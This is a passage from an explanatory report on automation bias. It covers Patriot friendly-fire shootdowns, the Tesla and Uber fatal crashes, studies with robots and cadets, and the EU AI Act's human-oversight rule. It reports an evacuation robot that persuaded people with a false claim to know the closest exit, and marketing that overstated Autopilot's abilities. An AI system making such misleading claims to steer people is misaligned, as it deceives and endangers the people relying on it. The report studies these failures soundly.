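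The online experiment compared three robots on a screen. After a disagreement, people reversed 67.9% of their labels with the humanoid and 68.9% with a box-like machine that had cameras and used the same speech. They reversed 65.1% with a version of the box that explained the task aloud but gave its opinions only as text. The humanoid body therefore did not visibly increase reversals, while conversation raised them by about four percentage points. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may consider a plain machine well suited to classifying images, and that a human-like body could matter more in tasks such as judging someone's intentions. That would fit the mixed evidence on appearance from other experiments.

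### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Military systems are usually right, so it is harder to tell when relying on them is a mistake than it would be with a system that gave random advice. Software in the US Army's Patriot missile-defense system classifies what the radar detects. Depending on the mode, the system either waits for a person to approve an attack or fires by itself unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

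Just before 3 a.m. on March 23, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

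The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defense. Their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system." It had covered generic threats, but not threats specific to Iraq or how to identify false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

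The inquiry also found faults that had nothing to do with the crew's trust:

- The Army had programmed the computer with very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The battery lacked one set of IFF codes, and the Tornado's own IFF had failed without warning its pilots.

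A US investigation reached a similar verdict on the crew, finding no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew probably did not show automation bias in the strict sense, which requires available contrary evidence and a reasonable chance to check it. They made the obvious check, and the lack of a reply supported the computer's warning. They could have gotten more evidence only by waiting, which could have killed them if the missile had been real.

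*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the bias to the organization. It describes 2002 Army guidance that made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system. Critics also faulted the training for relying on rote drills instead of practice in judgment. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring human approval did little good because the Army had trained operators to approve. In the terms used for robots, the Patriot had authority from its position as well as its expertise.

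The Army had reasons for this training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. As an illustration, suppose that the system recognizes every real missile and mistakes a friendly flight for a missile with probability *f*. The share of its missile warnings that are real is then

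9 / (9 + 41,000*f*).

If *f* is one in 1,000, only 18% of the warnings are real. With 900 missiles instead of nine, 96% would be real. The same software can therefore be trustworthy in one war but not in another, and a crew that has practiced only for heavy attacks has no way to recognize the difference.

The second shootdown, on April 2, killed a US Navy pilot in an F/A-18. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describes how Patriot batteries reported an incoming missile to a command center. Staff there may have taken the matching reports as independent confirmation, although systems with the same software can easily make the same mistake. The investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but their public summary gave no details, so it is hard to say how much trust in the machine contributed to this crew's error.

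Other explanations put less weight on trust. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, which had let the officers' skill at tracking aircraft decay. Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), traces military accidents, including those in 2003, to the way armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, specialists had already written a patch for a fault that appeared when the computer ran too long, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run it that long. These accounts are compatible with the inquiries, since a working IFF, narrower criteria or a slower crew might each have saved the Tornado.

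The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Human control has its own dangers, as the US Navy had already learned with Aegis, a similar system on ships. Kahn and colleagues explain that the Navy favored human decisions and taught sailors that parts of the system could fail. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian ships, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly tracked the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Trust in the Patriot also had benefits in 2003. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully, and none of the missiles did any damage.

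### Whether knowing about AI helps

If training can teach crews to trust a machine too much, people who understand the technology better might trust it the right amount. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then got a second opinion, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random.

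Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with a little background to rely on AI most, since such people would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. Their model predicts that people with no background switch their answers 20% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 25% for people in the middle of the scale and 16% for those at the top.

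The rise is better supported than the fall. For background *b*, the model is

log-odds of switching = *c* + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²,

where *c* stands for everything else. It peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of people scored below about 0.31. For most of them, then, more background went with more reliance. The figure of 16% applies to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the same equation gives about 19%. The raw averages peak earlier, close to the mean score of 0.22, so the turning point depends on the method.

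Less switching isn't necessarily better, because half of the advice was correct. Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that knowledge of AI improved people's judgment. Among people who had done poorly on the practice questions, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. People who were better at the task also deferred less. Those who got every practice question right switched 18% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

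### From the public to trained crews

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a reason to expect that people who identify aircraft for a living would do the task differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier seen no reason to expect this. In the later study, the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the original sample who were 25 or younger.

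In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training may explain the gap, but they couldn't test this. Cadets got 77% of the practice questions right and the public 52%, which is barely better than chance. Someone who can recognize the airplane needs less advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five questions give only a rough measure of skill. AI background made no significant difference in the same analysis, which is weak evidence against AI training as the cause. Timing may also have contributed, since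 the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots and their mistakes had become familiar.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that the cadets' caution didn't make them reject good advice more often. That figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which comes to about 519 trials, and the analysis has 516. It must therefore include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping a correct answer that the AI has confirmed isn't a rejection of its advice.

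Cadets are closer to military operators than Merced undergraduates are, but unlike real crews, they had no missile coming toward them and no standing instruction to trust the computer. Holbrook and colleagues say that their drone task does not resemble real targeting procedures, and call for studies of soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. Real crews might defer to a machine less than these participants did, or more. A crew that knows its equipment may notice a false alarm that a student would miss. But real equipment is also right far more often than a robot giving random advice, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

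Experience alone is unlikely to prevent this deference, since pilots and radiologists with years of practice have followed bad automated advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also fully trained. The content of training probably matters more than the amount. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in a real army it might be, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one.

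## Drivers who rely on automated cars

A partly automated car steers and brakes by itself, and the driver's job is to watch. It seldom tells the driver to do anything, whereas a Patriot crew had to act on the machine's warnings. Most such cars also have few human-like cues, unlike the talking simulator car that kept people calm in a crash. Drivers still rely on these cars too much. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, examined two deaths from March 2018 in which the person behind the wheel was not watching the road.

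### A swerve the driver had corrected before

On March 23, 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with steering that keeps the car in its lane. This is Level 2, or partial, automation, which means the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's records.

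The Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph toward a place where an exit lane split off to the left. A paved triangle and then a concrete barrier separated the lanes. Autopilot steered left into the triangle 5.9 seconds before the crash. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a car ahead, so it began to speed up toward the 75 mph the driver had set. The Tesla hit the damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph. The collision warning and automatic emergency brakes did not activate because Tesla had not designed them to detect such an object. The driver neither braked nor steered, although nothing blocked his view for the last 375 feet.

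The driver was probably looking at his phone. A strategy game was open on it, and its data use over the last 11.5 minutes was typical of online play, though the investigators couldn't tell whether he was holding the phone. Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel for 34% of the time it was on. In the final 19 minutes, the car displayed two warnings about this and followed one with a sound.

The NTSB listed Autopilot's limitations and the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, and attributed that failure to distraction and overreliance on the system. It also found that the car's poor monitoring of the driver had made it easier for him to stop paying attention, and that he would most likely have survived if road crews had replaced the crash cushion, which another car had wrecked 11 days earlier.

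This driver knew that Autopilot could fail there. He had told his family and a friend that it steered toward the barrier, and four days before his death he texted the friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning." The investigators found in 15 days of records that Autopilot had pulled left on two mornings at what appeared to be the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected it within two seconds. The game had also been active during his commute on one of those mornings.

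So he can't have thought the chance of a failure was negligible, which means his case doesn't fit neatly as an example of overtrust. Perhaps he overestimated his own ability to correct the swerve, rather than the car's abilities, since he had corrected it every time so far. He may also have been too absorbed in the game to notice where he was.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

Five days earlier, an Uber test car had killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car, a modified Volvo, drove itself along a mapped route while an operator supervised. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what happened:

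| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
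| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so could not predict her path. The engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. They relied on the operator to act during that second, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations in Volvo's later simulations.

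The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put it. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

Long glances away from the road are better evidence of reliance on automation than distraction alone, because people also use their phones in ordinary cars. The NTSB cites a 2018 survey in which 9.7% of American drivers were on some kind of phone at a typical daylight moment. On an earlier lap of the same road, the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car travels about a third of a mile in that time, and few people would look away for that long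 in a car that didn't steer itself.

### Failing to act when no warning comes

Both deaths involved omission errors, in which the person behind the wheel failed to intervene. Someone who follows a robot toward a fire, by contrast, has to walk there despite any evidence that the robot is wrong. Neither person was looking at the road at the critical moment, so neither weighed the car's driving against their own judgment, and perceived authority isn't needed to explain what they did. Mountain View comes closer to a commission error because the driver didn't correct a wrong steering movement, but he could have deferred to that movement only if he had noticed it.

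The Tempe operator may have come to expect a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted her that it was handing back control, and she took over three seconds later. Someone with that experience could easily take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The distinction matters for prevention. A person who sees the exit sign and still follows the robot needs a reason to doubt the robot. The driver in Mountain View already had good reason to doubt the car but still needed to look up.

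### Why rare failures are hard to catch

Decades of research on pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators have found that people are poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB's Tempe investigation cites evidence that people are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. One plausible reason is that drivers can watch the road for hours without seeing anything they need to act on, so each uneventful trip makes watching seem less worthwhile.

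Experience can't correct drivers' overreliance on automation when the dangerous failure is rare enough. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. If a failure like the fatal one happens once in 50,000 runs, an operator who makes 73 runs has about a 0.15% chance of encountering it.

Three imaginary cars show how better automation can produce more crashes. All of the numbers are invented:

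| Car | Fails once in | Share of failures the driver misses | Crashes once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 10 trips | 1% | 1,000 trips |
| Good | 100 trips | 20% | 500 trips |
| Excellent | 10,000 trips | 50% | 20,000 trips |

The good car fails a tenth as often as the clumsy one but crashes twice as often, because its driver is 20 times as likely to miss a failure. The excellent car's driver is even less attentive, but the car fails so rarely that crashes are rare too. Loss of vigilance therefore outweighs the benefit of reliability only when the share of failures that drivers miss rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Two crash investigations can't show how often that happens on real roads.

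The Mountain View crash fits this explanation less well than the Tempe crash does, because a swerve on two days out of 15 is not a rare failure. Autopilot may have worked well enough on the rest of the commute to make playing the game seem safe, but that is a guess.

The NTSB named the Tempe operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's weak oversight and poor safety culture as contributing factors. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine runs, so it makes no sense to rank the operator first among the causes. He adds that the word "complacency" wrongly places the fault in the person's mind.

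Green is right that Uber gave her a job people do badly. The company had also removed the second operator from the car five months before the crash. But watching a television show is different from letting your mind wander, and company policy banned phones. If most other operators did the same, the job was the main problem. Uber could have found out from the cameras it pointed at its operators, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings.

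### What the name "Autopilot" adds

Even a car that gives no orders can gain an expert's authority from its name and advertising. On December 16, 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's name "Autopilot" was misleading, according to the department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. The department also objected to Tesla's claim that its system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." It argued that such messages led to dangerous overreliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026).

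Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its sales by dropping the name Autopilot from its marketing. In January 2026 it also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). In February it sued to overturn the decision and regain the right to use the name. Tesla argues in its court filing that nobody could buy or use these features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they do not make the car autonomous. In an earlier statement, quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla had said that no customer had come forward with a problem.

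The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because buyers who believe an exaggerated name have no reason to complain until the car fails. Tesla's point about warnings is stronger. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's features and limits, and a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel appeared every time a driver switched the system on. The Mountain View driver's wife remembered someone telling him to do this. He resembled the pilots who shut down an engine without confirming a fire message, though they knew they should. His case weakens both sides' arguments, because the warnings didn't keep him attentive and a misleading name could hardly have hidden a fault that he had complained about himself.

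The Tempe crash also suggests that people can rely too much on automation even without a flattering product name or advertising to encourage them. Uber's operator did so even though she had three weeks of training and her whole job was to supervise a system still under development.

A system's name could still increase drivers' reliance on it. West Point cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers called an adviser "extensively tested." The DMV's judge had to decide whether Tesla's words were misleading, not whether they affect how long drivers look away from the road. Researchers could test that by giving people the same car and software, calling it "Autopilot" for half of them and "lane assistance" for the rest, and tracking their eyes. Comparing Tesla drivers before and after the company dropped the name would be a poorer test, because the software has also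 changed.

### The Florida verdict

A jury considered the name "Autopilot" in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee's Tesla Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph while he was bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot was on, and the car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

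In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). It ordered the company to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pretrial opinion also mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla used staged footage and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons."

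Tesla's lawyers called the plaintiffs' case a story that blamed the car when the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day. On appeal, the company argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a driver who wrongly believes that his car will stop for him may behave recklessly as a result. The jury allowed for both explanations when it split the fault.

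However, the verdict is poor evidence that the name "Autopilot" changed McGee's behavior, because the plaintiffs also argued that the car was defective, and the jurors could have based their decision on that.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the appeal was still before the Eleventh Circuit late in the year. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the award or at least reduce the punitive part. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't be punished when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

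Tesla did better in the Ninth Circuit, which in October 2026 decertified a class action by buyers who said Tesla had deceived them into believing its cars could fully drive themselves. The court found no proof that all of the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling leaves open whether the statement was false. In September, Tesla also settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

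Federal regulators are investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires the driver's constant attention. One investigation, opened in October 2025 after dozens of reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road, covers 2.9 million vehicles. Regulators say many of the drivers in these accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). A separate investigation, into how the system performs in poor visibility, has reached the last stage before a possible forced recall, according to Electrek.

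### Watching the driver

An automated car can monitor its driver if the driver can't be relied on to supervise it. Most makers began by monitoring the steering wheel. In the Mountain View Tesla, Autopilot detected a driver's hands by the slight turning force they put on the wheel. When the car was following another on a divided highway, Autopilot displayed its first warning after three minutes without that force. It sounded two alerts over the next 25 seconds and began to stop the car 5 seconds after that. A driver at 65 mph could therefore have traveled about 3.8 miles with no hands on the wheel before the car began to slow.

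Tesla shortened these times after the crash. European rules already required a visual warning within 15 seconds, but even that would have come too late in Mountain View, where the final hands-off period began about six seconds before impact. The larger problem is that a person can rest a hand on the wheel while playing a game. The NTSB concluded that steering force is an ineffective measure of whether a driver is engaged.

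A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention, and Cadillac's Super Cruise already used one in 2018 to track the driver's head. The Tempe crash shows how much the timing of an alert matters. The operator looked away for the last time about six seconds before impact, and by the NTSB's braking figures she had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. An alert after she had looked away for two seconds would have left her about two seconds to see the pedestrian and react. An alert after three seconds would have left about one, and an alert after seven would have come after the collision. The NTSB also cites a federal study in which drivers were more attentive when prompted after two seconds than after seven.

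Long glances are more dangerous than many short ones, even when they add up to the same time. Suppose that a driver looks away for a share *s* of the trip, in glances that each last *L* seconds, and that a hazard appears at a random moment and leaves *W* seconds to look up. When *L* is longer than *W*, the chance of looking up too late is

*s* × (*L* − *W*) / *L*.

Ignoring reaction time, if *s* is 0.34, as in Tempe, and *W* is 2 seconds, a driver who looks away from the road for 5 seconds at a time has about a 20% chance of not looking up in time. A driver who looks away for 1.5 seconds at a time always looks up in time. A monitor that breaks up long glances could therefore prevent crashes without making drivers watch the road constantly.

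Uber adopted this kind of monitoring when it resumed testing in December 2018. If an operator looked away for several seconds, the system immediately alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also put a second person back in the car. The NTSB said that these changes began to address the failures in oversight, but this was a judgment about the design, not a measured drop in crashes.

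Public records of recent crashes do little to show whether monitoring drivers saves lives. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly US crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on. Researchers can't calculate risk from a crash count without the distance driven, and knowing that the system was engaged doesn't establish whether the driver was paying attention. They would also need to know where each driver was looking and what alerts the car had given, but the public federal crash records are redacted.

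## The European rule on automation bias and the remedies tested so far

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on people knowing about automation bias, whereas a camera that detects a driver's wandering eyes works even if the driver has never heard of it. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article calls this tendency automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

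### Whom the rule binds

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

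Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. A second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one in five false matches, independently of the other, both will confirm only one in 25. But if they confirm the same false matches because they trust the same machine, one in five will still be confirmed by both.

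The rule would have protected few of the people in the robot experiments, because it concerns those whose job is to oversee the system. Someone who follows a guide robot out of a smoky building or holds a door for a delivery robot is not an overseer. A patient at home is not a deployer, since the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act also exempts purely military systems such as Patriot batteries.

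### Which robots count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or law enforcement, or because it is part of a regulated product. The second route matters more for robots. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), a British government paper, sets out two conditions for AI in machinery to be high-risk. The AI must be a safety component, meaning that it is intended to protect people or property, or that its failure could endanger them. The machine must also be of a type that requires an independent safety assessment, even if its maker can opt out by following official standards. The department thinks few machines currently meet both conditions.

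The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the first condition with home heating. AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, but AI that only schedules the heating is not. By the same reasoning, AI that directs people out of a burning building is probably a safety component and AI that shows visitors to a meeting room probably isn't, though the Georgia Tech robot appeared to do both jobs.

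Most robots are legally machinery, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery off the list of products to which Article 14 applies directly. The Commission must instead write requirements reflecting those of the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot that counts as a medical device can still fall under Article 14.

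The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, for example with words, gestures or facial expressions, and to communicate what they are going to do and why. This should help workers predict a robot's movements, but it also encourages human-like cues and explanations, which have increased deference in some experiments. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, mostly covers physical hazards such as collisions. Work on a standard for humanoids has focused on the danger of them falling over.

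The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. A model first sold before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the requirements as long as its design doesn't change significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus weakened a related duty too. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

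### Objections to a duty of awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act gives the duty to providers although deployers control many causes of the bias, including workload, training and working conditions. A hospital that asks one nurse to supervise ten robots makes deference likely, even if the manual is good. They argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers also have to address the bias. They also fear that providers will treat the rule as a duty to print a notice. The Tesla driver in Mountain View had a manual with more than 50 warnings.

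The rule will also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that someone was biased. A court would need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness threshold, yet a recruiter might still judge the selection fair. Without agreement on whether it was fair, a court could not decide whether accepting the system's list was a mistake.

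This is less of a problem for robots, since investigators can usually find out whether an exit was blocked. They would still struggle to show that a particular person chose it because of automation bias rather than tiredness or confusion. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of an overseer's decisions.

Another weakness is that the rule exempts some systems whose use would otherwise make them high-risk. A provider can decide for itself that its system qualifies, for instance because the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. But if the reviewer tends to defer to the machine, that review may not be an effective safeguard.

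### Whether warnings help

Article 14 assumes that being aware of automation bias helps people resist it. The experiments provide only indirect evidence, because researchers warned participants that a machine could fail, not that people tend to rely on machines too much. Even so, the results are discouraging. Skitka's students knew the automated aid could make mistakes and still followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

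Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, told 80 students that a robotic dog was still in training and might make mistakes. Each student and the dog took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes with clues to a code. A hidden operator made the dog either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and either attentive or aloof. The attentive dog followed the student around, danced when the student found a useful cube, and hung its head when the cube was useless.

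The researchers repeated the warning before the second task, a set of nine visual puzzles. Students saw the dog's recommended answer before giving their own, and the dog was wrong on five puzzles. Students whose dog had been incompetent but attentive adopted its wrong answers about as often as those whose dog had been competent. They did so more often than students whose dog had been incompetent and aloof, though the difference was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). One student said of an attentive dog that had searched badly, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time."

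Every student heard the warnings, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Some students would have chosen the dog's wrong answers even without its advice, especially on the harder puzzles. But despite the warnings, students evidently gave less weight to the dog's poor record when it acted attentive.

### A healthcare robot that disagrees with its user

A robot could also tell people specifically where its advice comes from. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, tested this with 176 people, who watched a video of a family healthcare robot and imagined being its user. At 4 PM, the robot says the user's medication is due, but the user remembers it being due at 5 PM. When questioned, one version of the robot only restates the schedule, while the other cites its records and an iPad on the family's shared account as the source. The researchers also varied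 how sociable the robot was.

Overall, 113 people said they would take the medication at the time the robot gave and 53 at the time the user remembered, so 68% of those who chose between the two followed the robot. Of the 88 people who saw the less transparent robot, 61 (69%) followed it, compared with 52 of the 88 (59%) who saw the more transparent one. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of transparency. However, the 95% interval for the effect runs from a decrease of 24 percentage points in following the robot to an increase of 4 points, so transparency may have reduced deference considerably.

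It clearly changed what people thought had gone wrong:

| Most likely reason for the disagreement | Robot disclosed little | Robot disclosed much | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user had made a mistake | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| The robot had malfunctioned or had wrong information | 20% | 19% | 46% |
| Someone else had changed the robot's information | 5% | 35% | 34% |

If people who gave the same explanation were equally likely to follow the robot in either version, this shift would reduce following by roughly 15 percentage points. The actual reduction was 10 points. Disclosure may therefore work by giving people a reason to doubt the robot instead of themselves. But participants chose a time before they explained the disagreement, so some may have blamed the user's memory to justify having followed the robot.

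Most of the participants did not clearly overtrust the robot, although Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a tendency to do so. People do forget when to take their medication, and the participants' only evidence for 5 PM was a fictional user's statement. The 16 people who blamed the robot and still followed it are stronger evidence of overtrust, though some may have thought that an hour made little difference.

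### Explanations that made people follow

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations from a robot that had just performed badly. Online participants followed the robot through a virtual office to a meeting room, and on the way it drove in a figure eight around some cubicles. Then an emergency began, with a countdown on the screen. A crowd ran left while the robot directed people to an equally distant exit on the right.

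About 60 people saw each of four messages. The researchers compared them with a group from an earlier experiment, in which the robot displayed no message:

| The robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

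Only the last two messages made people significantly more likely to follow the robot than no message did. The most effective one was false, since neither exit was closer. Adding "because I am a robot" gave people no useful information and made little difference compared with just asking, so the experiment doesn't show that people respond to empty reasons.

In a second test, the robot explained at length how it knew the exits and used its camera to find a clear one. This persuaded 39% of people, compared with 42% for the short claim, and they took about 7.5 seconds longer to get out. Nayyar and colleagues report the delay as highly significant (*p* = 0.004), but their test statistic, *t*(29) = 2.04, gives a *p* of about 0.05.

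Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explanations from decision-support software did not consistently reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions, and sometimes increased it. An explanation can help someone detect a mistake only if it contains something they can check, and someone with seconds to leave a building can hardly check which exit is closer.

### The cost of too little trust

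Persuading 44% of people to follow a robot is a success if the robot is right. In the group that saw no message, 78% followed the crowd. If the crowd's exit had been blocked, most of them would have gone to the wrong door because they trusted the robot too little. A well-timed apology or a confident claim could save them, but either could also lead people into danger if the robot is wrong.

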